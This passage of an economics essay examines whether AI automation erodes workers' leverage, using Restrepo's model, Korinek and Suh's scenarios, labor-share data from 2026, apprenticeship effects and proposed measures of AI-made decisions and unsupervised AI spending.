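The missing young workers in the ADP data amount to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs, so their absence has hardly changed how many people employers depend on. But leverage also depends on how much employers and governments would lose if people stopped working, and that can change while employment stays the same. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which people keep working although their work hardly matters to total output. Pascual Restrepo is one of the two economists behind the task model and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

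### What work is worth once computers can do it

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do each kind of work that the economy needs. The amount of any one kind is

X = L + Q/α

where L is labor, Q is the computing power that goes into the work, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labor. As long as nobody knows how to make a computer do the work, α is infinite.

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also assumes that total computing power grows without limit. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate every kind of work, but doing so is not always worthwhile. An AI therapist as good as the best human one might need so much computing power that people would rather use it for something else.

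Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include energy production, logistics and science. The rest of the economy can grow while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed and its price stays limited. He suggests that this category includes hospitality, the arts, customer support and even academic economics.

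In this model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, its amount would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy. At some point it becomes worthwhile to put computers on that work as well. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, by which two trading partners gain when each specializes in what it does relatively well, but leaving that work entirely to people would keep the bottleneck in place.

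People then earn what their work saves in computing power:

wage = A × α

A is the value of the output that one more unit of computing power produces, and α is the number of units a computer would need to do an hour of the most computing-intensive work a person can do. Suppose A is $2 and an insurer's clerk can write letters, which would take a computer 3 units per hour of her time, or settle disputed claims, which would take 15. Her α is therefore 15, and she earns $30 an hour settling claims. If she asked for $35, the insurer would use a computer.

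For supplementary work that computers leave to people, A × α is only an upper limit on wages. If replacing a tour guide takes 40 units of compute an hour, guides can't earn more than $80 an hour. They may earn only $25 because there are many of them, and at that wage automating the job isn't worth the cost.

Computing power stays valuable as it becomes plentiful, because firms can use it to expand all the bottleneck work together. So A levels off, and wages with it, while output keeps growing as fast as computing power. Labor's share of output therefore goes to zero, even if everyone still has a job.

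### A smaller share with no job lost

Suppose labor and computing power each earn 100 at the start. Everyone then keeps the same job at the same real wage, while income from computing power doubles six times.

| Doublings | Labor income | Computing income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 800 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 100 | 1,600 | 5.9% |
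| 5 | 100 | 3,200 | 3.0% |
| 6 | 100 | 6,400 | 1.5% |

Payroll records would show no change in jobs or pay over the period. But a general strike by all workers would have cut output by half at the start and by only 1.5 percent at the end.

People have more leverage than their labor share suggests when computers cannot yet replace them. In the table, the contributions of labor and computing power add up. If they multiply instead, as they do in the task model when σ is 1, neither produces anything without the other. With a labor share of 50 percent, output then falls by 29 percent if half the workers stop, and to zero if all of them do. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in his AGI economy "we would not be missed."

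He gauges the possible scale by comparing computers with brains. He puts a brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, with a distant upper limit of 10^54. At that limit, human work would be a negligible part of the total. But on these figures, 8 billion brains add up to at least 8 × 10^24 operations per second, about 8,000 times what the world's computers can do now. The comparison is a poor guide to timing, because software may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

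### Objections to the model

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Some of them could set up a zone without AGI, where they would produce and earn what they did before. If markets are competitive and nobody gains by doing this, workers must already earn at least that much.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), who discussed his paper at a conference, were less confident. In *Discussion*, they point out that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. The remaining shift to full automation could still lower wages, especially if AI takes over workers' most expert tasks.

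The zone without AGI would also have to compete with AI companies for land, energy and minerals. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument then fails for wages, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. A worker who owns no land or other scarce resources could still be worse off, because that total can rise while wages fall.

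The most important objection for the question of leverage is Thompson and colleagues' warning that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers would no longer earn what they add to output. In the model, workers earn that amount however weak their bargaining position is. The finding that wages hold up therefore assumes that markets and laws will keep protecting people whom nobody needs, which proponents of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis doubt.

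Demand for human work could also keep the labor share from disappearing. Thompson and colleagues note that computers can hardly replace athletes, because audiences pay for human effort. This alone changes little, since the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of sport. But they also note that people buy different things as they get richer, including more healthcare, education and entertainment. If people spent a steady fraction of their growing income on work they wanted humans to do, the labor share would not go to zero.

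The growth of computing power isn't guaranteed either. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 percent a year in 1994–2003 but by 4 percent a year in 2015–2018. But better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training computation would have. These trends affect how soon Restrepo's economy could arrive more than what it would look like.

### Is there a limit to the complexity of human work?

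In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work down into very small mental steps and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. In the model, automation advances steadily up this ranking. Machines can eventually do everything if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can get, but otherwise some tasks always remain for people.

They think a limit is plausible because the brain itself has finite computing power. This also casts doubt on new tasks as a remedy. The seemingly new task of writing prompts for AI consists of old steps, such as deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, so a machine that can do all the steps can do the new task.

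Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

- With no upper limit and slow automation, output and wages both grow at about 2 percent a year.
- With a limit that machines reach in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
- With a limit that machines reach in five years, wages collapse after about three.
- With a burst of automation followed by a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

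Everyone is always employed in all four simulations because the model has no unemployment, so a headcount would be the same in the best case as in the worst.

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people, if there are too few of those tasks to employ everyone. With ten units of capital per unit of labor, this happens once machines can do 10/11, or about 91 percent, of the tasks. Some people then have to work on tasks that machines can also do, where they earn no more than a machine, and competition brings everyone else's wage down to the same level.

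With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls 64 percent, from about 1.40 to 0.50. It would also be 0.50 with no automation. This helps reconcile the model with Restrepo's, because workers can lose most of what they earn now and still, as Restrepo argues, be no worse off than they would be without automation.

Even without an upper limit, the result depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks compared with how fast capital accumulates. The table applies their formulas to three speeds.

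| Remaining tasks automated per year | Long-run output growth | Long-run wage growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | Settles at 57% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | Falls toward zero |
| 20% | 18% | None, after a collapse | Falls toward zero |

In the middle row, people have jobs and their pay doubles about every six years, yet their share of the economy's income falls almost to zero. (Korinek and Suh write that the labor share rises to 100 percent in this case, but that must be a slip, since output grows faster than wages.) Adding a fixed supply of minerals to the simulation with slow automation makes wages peak after about ten years, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

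The model also treats the speed of automation as given. A blog post by lydianottingham, *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share*, objects that high human wages are a reason to automate, so a world of endlessly complex tasks might not protect people for long. The post also notes that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is inspired by the 20-year scenario, in which the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Anyone who believes there is no such limit has less reason to accept the chart, but could expect people to stay protected only if automation were also slow.

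### Headcount and indispensability

A group's leverage depends on what others lose if it stops working, which may have little to do with its size. The insurer has 90 clerks and five people who check the software's decisions. If new software could replace all the clerks tomorrow for 5 percent more than their pay, but the firm could not do any business without the checkers, the five checkers would have more leverage than the 90 clerks.

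| | Clerks | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 5 |
| Total weekly pay | $90,000 | $7,700 |
| Firm's weekly loss if all of them walk out | $4,500 | $165,000 |
| Loss per person | $50 | $33,000 |

If the firm replaced the clerks, it would cut 95 percent of its jobs but still depend on people almost as much as before. If the software instead became able to check its own decisions, the checkers would lose their leverage immediately, perhaps years before anyone lost a job.

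*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that growth in AI labor has to come with growth in human oversight, because AI work nobody has verified can look useful while it damages the economy. If so, people who can judge AI's work would keep a great deal of leverage for as long as AI cannot do the judging reliably.

But a few powerful workers may bargain only for themselves. A government that depends on 10,000 engineers has a reason to keep them happy, but no similar reason to build schools for everyone else. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern in wages. When workers in their model differ in skill, an ever-smaller group of superstars can earn ever-higher wages while automation devalues most other people's work.

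These positions may not last either. In Restrepo's model, the transition is gradual if computing power is scarce, because firms automate each task only when they can spare the capacity. If the obstacle is know-how, people whose work nobody can yet automate earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as someone learns how to automate it.

### Beginners and the supply of experts

Beginners have little leverage today. A law firm would manage a month without its first-year associates more easily than a month without its partners. Beginners matter because of what they will be able to do in ten or twenty years if someone trains them.

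Firms are reluctant to pay to teach skills that an employee can take to a competitor. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, entry-level jobs solve this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. If AI does the review instead, the associate loses the work that paid for her training.

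AI also makes fully trained people more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training them. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects using the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $400 an hour and the novice $100, a ratio of 4. If better AI raises these figures to $500 and $200, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the trained lawyer produces more than before. Below the threshold, the senior has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end such careers.

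*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Kim, 2026) reports Rayo's view of the worst case, in which society loses knowledge instead of accumulating it. Rayo suggests universities could teach general principles that let graduates start above the level AI reaches alone. Firms could also ask trainees to work for lower pay after their training, or governments could subsidize the training, but both would be costly.

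A loss of expertise shows up much later than a loss of jobs. Suppose a profession takes in 25 beginners a year, everyone stays for 40 years, and it takes ten years to become an expert. The profession has 1,000 members, of whom 750 are experts. If the intake falls to 20 a year, the number of members starts falling immediately, but the number of experts doesn't start falling for ten years. At that point there are 950 members and still 750 experts. After 20 years there are 900 members and 700 experts, and eventually 800 and 600.

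Workers can end up less skilled even when employment doesn't fall. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide assumes that beginners become exactly as skilled as the expert they work for. When AI takes over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners. Every beginner still has a job, but more of them learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors themselves.

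With Ide's illustrative values, which are not a forecast, automation immediately raises output by 68 percent but cuts growth from 30 percent to 10 percent per period. A period seems to be about a decade. After three periods, output is slightly below where it would have been without the new automation. The result reverses if AI lets the best experts run enough extra projects to take on more beginners than before. New tasks for beginners also speed up the spread of skills. Ide therefore recommends tracking which firms young workers join and who mentors them. So far, only anecdotes suggest that graduates are moving to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

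A shortage of experts would at first give the remaining experts more leverage, as long as AI could not do their work. People could lose leverage later if nobody learns to settle disputed claims or check an AI's decisions. An insurer or a government could then no longer go back to using people, even if the AI served it badly. Workers could not put pressure on it by threatening to withhold their labor, because they would not know how to do the work.

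### Fewer jobs, but not less leverage

Experienced workers in exposed occupations seem to be doing well. Their employment has held up in the ADP data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice.

Wage data support the same conclusion. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares the pay of experienced workers and beginners in 205 occupations. The median premium for experience is 40 percent. In occupations with no premium, one standard deviation more AI exposure is associated with wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points lower per year. In occupations with the highest premiums, the same increase in exposure is associated with growth about 0.2 points higher. These differences are modest but not trivial,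 since average wage growth was only about 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend.

Davis's figures for computer systems design show that a job count alone can mislead. Since the fall of 2022, employment in the industry has dropped by 5 percent, but average weekly pay has risen by 16.7 percent, not adjusted for inflation, so total pay has grown by about 11 percent. In the whole economy, employment grew by 2.5 percent and average weekly pay by 7.5 percent, so total pay grew by about 10 percent. The industry's total pay has therefore kept up with the national total despite the loss of jobs. Average pay may have risen partly because firms hired fewer beginners, but that would not affect the comparison of total pay.

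Rising pay for experienced workers whose work AI complements doesn't show that their leverage is secure, because we would expect their pay to rise both if AI could never replace them and if it were about to. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent.

Employment can also fall because people need employers less. If hourly wages rose by 20 percent and employment fell by 10 percent because people could afford to retire earlier, total pay would rise by 8 percent and workers would be harder to replace. People who stop working may also keep their votes and savings.

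### Steady jobs, but less leverage

Laws and customs can preserve jobs even after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep labor scarce and wages growing. But people in these jobs would depend on laws or customs that others could change, while workers who can't be replaced need no such protection. A judge who can still overrule the software also has authority that a tour guide with an equally secure job lacks.

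Jobs can also outlast most of the tasks in them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job disappears only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If each task is equally likely to be automated, independently of the others, the share of jobs that still need a person is 1 − β^τ, where β is the share of tasks that machines can do and τ is the number of core tasks in a job. For jobs with five core tasks, this gives:

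| Tasks that machines can do | Jobs that still need a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 5% |

Machines could take over half of all tasks while only 3 percent of these jobs disappeared. Real tasks are not independent. Software that can draft a letter can probably also summarize one, so whole jobs would disappear sooner than the table suggests. According to the study, the economy could also keep jobs for people while no longer needing workers' savings to pay for further automation. Companies would then depend less on workers as investors too, and job counts would not show this.

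## Which other measures would show a loss of leverage, and what do they show now?

In the third quarter of 2026, employee compensation (wages and benefits) was 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income (GDI), according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). GDI is what people and companies earn from production in the country, and in theory it equals GDP. The United States is on track for its first year with employee compensation below half of GDI since records began in 1929.

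The labor share is a better test of whether displacement exceeds reinstatement than counts of young workers in exposed jobs, because it also reflects work in occupations that have no statistical code yet. But taxes, prices and profit margins affect it too.

### Three measures of the labor share

The US government publishes two main measures, which cover different parts of the economy. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, calculates a third in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026).

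| Measure | Latest value | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation share | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | All income from production in the country |
| Business labor share | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | Output of nonfarm businesses, about 76% of GDP |
| Prakken's adjusted share | 61% in 2022, with no decline by early 2026 | Income of private nonfarm businesses, minus taxes on production and imports |

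The business labor share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is 52.8 percent, its lowest value since the series began in 1947. It differs from the 49.6 percent compensation share because the two measures cover different things, so the gap does not show that labor lost three points in one quarter. If ten of the insurer's clerks became freelancers and did the same work for the same money, the compensation share would fall, because their earnings would count as business income in GDI. The business labor share would change little, because the Bureau adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work. GDI also includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which lowers the compensation share because almost none of that rent is pay for work.

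Prakken objects that the business labor share counts taxes as income that workers and owners could divide. Suppose businesses produce $100 of value added, including $8 of import duties and similar taxes, and pay their workers $54. The labor share is 54 percent, or 58.7 percent without the taxes. The government then raises duties by $2, and firms pass the cost on to customers. The labor share drops to 52.9 percent because value added is now $102, although workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. Without the taxes, the share is still 58.7 percent.

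US customs duties have risen sharply, so this correction matters. After making it, Prakken finds that the labor share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022 but did not fall between ChatGPT's release and March 2026, when his data end. If he is right, there was no fall in that period for AI to explain. He acknowledges that national totals could hide early effects in vulnerable industries and that the data may change.

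Prakken considers a falling labor share the "surefire marker" of AI agents. Agents can replace some workers almost perfectly and are getting cheaper quickly, so firms should shift spending toward them. The lack of a fall is therefore informative, but a fall would not prove that AI had caused it.

### Prices, profits and a long decline

The business labor share has fallen roughly 11 points since 2000, and most of that decline came before generative AI. The share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*), and since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). About 7 or more of the 11 points were therefore lost long before ChatGPT.

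The share then fell by 0.9 percentage points in the second quarter of 2026, from 53.7 to 52.8 percent. Rising prices explain most of that drop. The labor share equals the labor cost of a unit of output divided by that unit's price. In the business sector including farms, labor cost per unit rose at an annual rate of 1.2 percent that quarter, while prices rose at 7.4 percent. Over three months, this difference lowers the labor share by about 1.5 percent, or 0.8 points.

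Output per hour grew at a rate of only 1.2 percent. If it had not grown at all, and pay and prices had risen as they did, about four-fifths of the drop would remain. In an interview in *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, describes the inflation of that spring and summer as oil-driven. Wages usually lag inflation, so some of the drop may reverse.

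The third quarter looks more like automation. Output per hour grew at a 3.6 percent rate and labor cost per unit fell at a 0.7 percent rate, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But output per hour also rises when firms make goods they haven't sold yet. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton attributes the main change in GDP growth from the previous quarter to such inventories. He used a first estimate of 3.4 percent growth, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised to 4.3 percent.

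Over a longer period, productivity doesn't yet show an unusual boom. It grew by 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2026, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947. Output has recently grown with almost no increase in hours worked. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) suggests early effects of AI as one possible reason, along with greater efficiency and better use of existing staff. Daco thinks the gains mostly predate the AI boom and come from a decade of older automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring after the pandemic.

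Profits have grown much faster than pay. At nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose by 17.8 percent in the year to the second quarter, while labor cost per unit rose by 0.4 percent. Daco puts profit margins at a record 14.9 percent of GDP. Companies can widen their margins by using market power to raise prices or by using AI to cut costs, and we can't tell which from high profits alone.

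The pattern across industries is more useful for judging whether AI is lowering the labor share. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) reports an analysis by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found that the labor share has fallen since the pandemic much as it did in earlier recessions, and that the fall came from changes within industries. Automation also lowers the labor share within industries, so this doesn't rule out AI. But Richard Audoly, one of the economists, said that the share seems to be falling across all industries. An AI effect should be larger in insurance than in construction, so a fall in every industry fits inflation, market power or the business cycle better.

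AI has probably contributed little to the fall in the labor share so far. Scheid describes it as a leading contributor since the pandemic, citing economists who point to heavy spending on data centers and to firms that delay hiring. But spending on data centers does not show that AI has taken over people's tasks. The missing young workers' pay would amount to at most about 0.4 percentage points of labor share, less than half of what labor lost in the second quarter of 2026, so their absence can't explain much of the decline either.

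### Was the share stable for a century?

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labor's share of US GDP had been stable at around 60 percent for over a century. In November 2026, however, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War but began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). By early 2025, the business labor share was about 55 percent.

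Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure, because Kulveit and colleagues use figures for the whole economy. These figures come from the Penn World Table, which goes back only to 1950.

Their argument depends only on the economy's need for people's work, not on a constant labor share. But because the share has been declining for 25 years, a further fall after 2022 could be a continuation of the old trend. If the share had been constant for a century, a clear fall after 2022 would suggest that something new had happened.

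American workers have lost about a sixth of their share of business income since 2000. If the labor share is a good measure of leverage, they should already have lost some influence over companies and the government. It is hard to tell whether they have, and so whether the measure is a good one, because so much else in American politics changed over the same years.

### AI's share of GDP

To measure AI's share of GDP, as Kulveit and colleagues propose, statisticians would have to separate AI's income from that of the companies that make and use it. Suppose the insurer rents its claims software for $400,000 a year. The software company spends $100,000 of this on electricity and other supplies and $100,000 on its engineers, which leaves $200,000 that one could attribute to the AI. If the insurer had built the software, the same income would be part of its profits, and nobody outside the firm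 could identify it.

AI's income is also a poor guide to how much work it does. If competition cuts the rent to $40,000 while the software handles the same claims, AI's share of GDP shrinks, but the insurer depends on the software as much as before. One could instead value the work at what people would charge to do it. That would exaggerate AI's role wherever firms use it only because it is cheap, for work they would never have paid people to do.

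The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, could estimate AI's share in a satellite account, a supplementary calculation like the one it makes for tourism. It would need AI companies' revenue by type of customer and a survey of firms that run their own systems.

Trade and investment statistics already cover AI hardware. According to Roytburg, net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, or about 1.4 percent of GDP, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. But an imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it, because the national accounts add it as an investment and subtract it as an import. Econbrowser makes the same point about AI investment in the third quarter. These figures show how fast companies are building AI capacity, but not how much income AI earns or who controls it.

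### From wages to AI bills

Company accounts could show substitution more directly if researchers could track what the same firm pays its workers and its AI suppliers over time. Payroll companies have the data on workers' pay, and banks or accounting-software providers have much of the data on payments to AI suppliers.

Spending on AI does not by itself show how much labor AI has replaced. Suppose a publisher spends $100,000 a year on freelance writers. The next year it spends $79,000 on writers and $2,000 on AI. The AI bill is only 2.5 percent of what the publisher still pays writers, but each dollar of it has replaced more than $10 of labor. A software company might spend much more on AI, $20,000 for each programmer, and keep all of its programmers.

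Online freelance marketplaces offer partial evidence, because clients there can switch from a person to AI without dismissing an employee. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes several studies of these marketplaces. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21 percent compared with postings for more manual work. Postings for image creation fell by 17 percent. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest drops in short-term jobs. They also found that demand in fields that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices.

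That split resembles the one between experienced staff and beginners in the payroll data, which don't include freelancers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that online marketplaces are a small part of the labor market and mostly involve short contracts with individuals. Data from them leave out what happens inside teams and firms, where an employer can move a clerk to other work. The 21 percent figure measures job postings, so it doesn't show how much money went to AI instead.

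### Decisions that AI makes

Income and spending can't show who is in charge. To measure that, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, such as those about hiring, investment and suppliers.

The result would depend on what counts as a major decision. Software already recommends products, trades shares and plans deliveries. Suppose a company's software places a million advertising bids of $1 each while its managers make ten investments of $10 million each. The software makes almost all the decisions but allocates only about 1 percent of the money.

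It is also hard to tell who made a decision when a person has to approve what AI recommends. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommended rejections a day and overturns two. The clerk may be approving almost anything the software recommends, or the software may have been right 998 times. An auditor could find out by planting mistakes among the recommendations. If clerks catch 80 out of 100 planted mistakes, they are still checking the recommendations, but if they catch only five, the software is effectively making the decisions.

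Companies could calculate approval and overturn rates from their own records, and regulators could require banks and insurers to report these rates in a common format. The Census Bureau could ask about delegated decisions in its business surveys, though managers might not know the answer or want to give it.

Surveys of the tasks that workers delegate to AI, such as Epoch AI's, are a weak substitute for measuring who makes decisions. A worker might report using AI to draft a letter rejecting a claim, but that answer does not show who decided to reject it.

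### Money that AI spends

Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring unsupervised AI spending, which is the money AI systems spend without human oversight, not the money companies spend on AI. Suppose the insurer lets an AI agent order car repairs of up to $500 each without asking anyone. If the agent orders 2,000 repairs in a month at an average of $300, it has spent $600,000 unsupervised, out of a possible $1 million for that many repairs. The $500 limit is the authority people have delegated, and the spending shows how much of it the agent uses.

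Banks and card networks process the payments AI agents make, but they would need a way to distinguish them from people's payments in order to count them. Companies know which accounts their agents can use, so auditors could collect the figures from companies. The auditors would have to leave out payments that follow a fixed rule, such as monthly rent, because the software makes no decision about them.

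People could still control the budget even if the total were high, for example if the insurer checked a sample of repairs every week and could lower the limit at any time. A high total would be more worrying if nobody checked the purchases afterward, or if the insurer could no longer arrange repairs without the agent.

### What four hypotheses predict

At least four hypotheses are compatible with the decline in early-career employment. AI may have had no effect, and the decline may have come from interest rates, remote work and a weak job market. AI may have displaced beginners temporarily, until enough new tasks appear. It may displace people permanently while they keep their leverage through votes, ownership of capital or transfers. Or it may displace them permanently and leave them without enough leverage of any kind, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts. The table shows what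 each hypothesis predicts.

| | No AI effect | Temporary displacement | Lasting displacement, leverage kept | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career hiring in exposed jobs | Recovers when the other causes fade | Falls, then recovers, partly in new occupations | Stays low | Stays low and falls in other jobs too |
| Mid-career employment | Follows the business cycle | Holds up | Falls as AI takes over harder tasks | Falls, or survives in jobs without authority |
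| Wages | Follow their earlier trend | Lag behind output, then catch up | Lag behind output | Lag behind output |
| New job titles | Appear at the usual rate | Appear faster than usual | Appear too slowly, or AI does the new work | Appear too slowly, or AI does the new work |
| Labor share | Changes with prices, taxes and profit margins | Falls, then recovers | Falls and stays low | Falls and stays low |
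| Delegated decisions | Few major ones | AI advises and people decide | AI makes many, but people can reverse them | AI makes most, and people cannot reverse them |

So far, early-career employment in exposed jobs has fallen, mid-career employment has held up and base pay has changed little. This pattern fits temporary displacement, but lasting displacement and disempowerment could begin the same way. It is also possible that AI has had no effect. The next table shows which hypotheses each measure could separate and roughly how long that would take. The times are judgments, not model estimates.

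| Measure | What it could separate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career hiring | No AI effect from lasting displacement | 2 to 5 years |
| Mid-career employment | Temporary from lasting displacement | About 10 years |
| Wages | Very little without the other measures | 3 to 5 years |
| New job titles | Temporary from lasting displacement | 5 to 10 years |
| Labor share | Temporary from lasting displacement | About 5 years, or less if AI displaces people quickly |
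| Delegated decisions | Kept leverage from disempowerment | 1 to 2 years after firms begin to keep records |

Early-career hiring changes fastest, but it becomes informative only once the general job market recovers. If hiring then picks up everywhere except in jobs exposed to AI, it will be harder to blame the gap on interest rates or a general slowdown, though remote work could still explain some of it. If hiring in exposed jobs recovers too, AI may have had no effect or may have displaced workers only temporarily, and only new job titles or changes in tasks could help show which.

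Mid-career employment will take longer to show a loss of leverage because the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 will not all be 35 or older until 2035. New job titles are also slow to enter the census index. Job ads would reveal new work sooner, but employers often give old jobs new names.

Wages are a poor test because in the task model they can rise or fall under lasting displacement. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.2 percent, while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, fell 0.1 percent. Lasting displacement could produce this gap, but so could a burst of inflation.

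The labor share comes out every quarter, but its short-term swings can hide a slow trend. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures for 1987 to 2017 imply that displacement, after subtracting reinstatement, lowered the labor share by about 0.2 points a year. At that rate, the share would take about five years to fall as much as it did in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If AI tripled the rate, the same fall would take a little over a year and a half.

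Employment and income measures cannot distinguish lasting displacement in which people keep their leverage from disempowerment, because people lose work and income share in both. Two other measures would help. The first is the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on people's pay and spending, which shows how far the government still depends on them and can already be estimated from public accounts. The second is delegated decisions, provided that auditors also test whether people can reverse them. For example, an insurer could switch off its claims software for one day a year to see whether its staff can still settle claims. This test could reveal a loss of control even if no clerks had lost their jobs.
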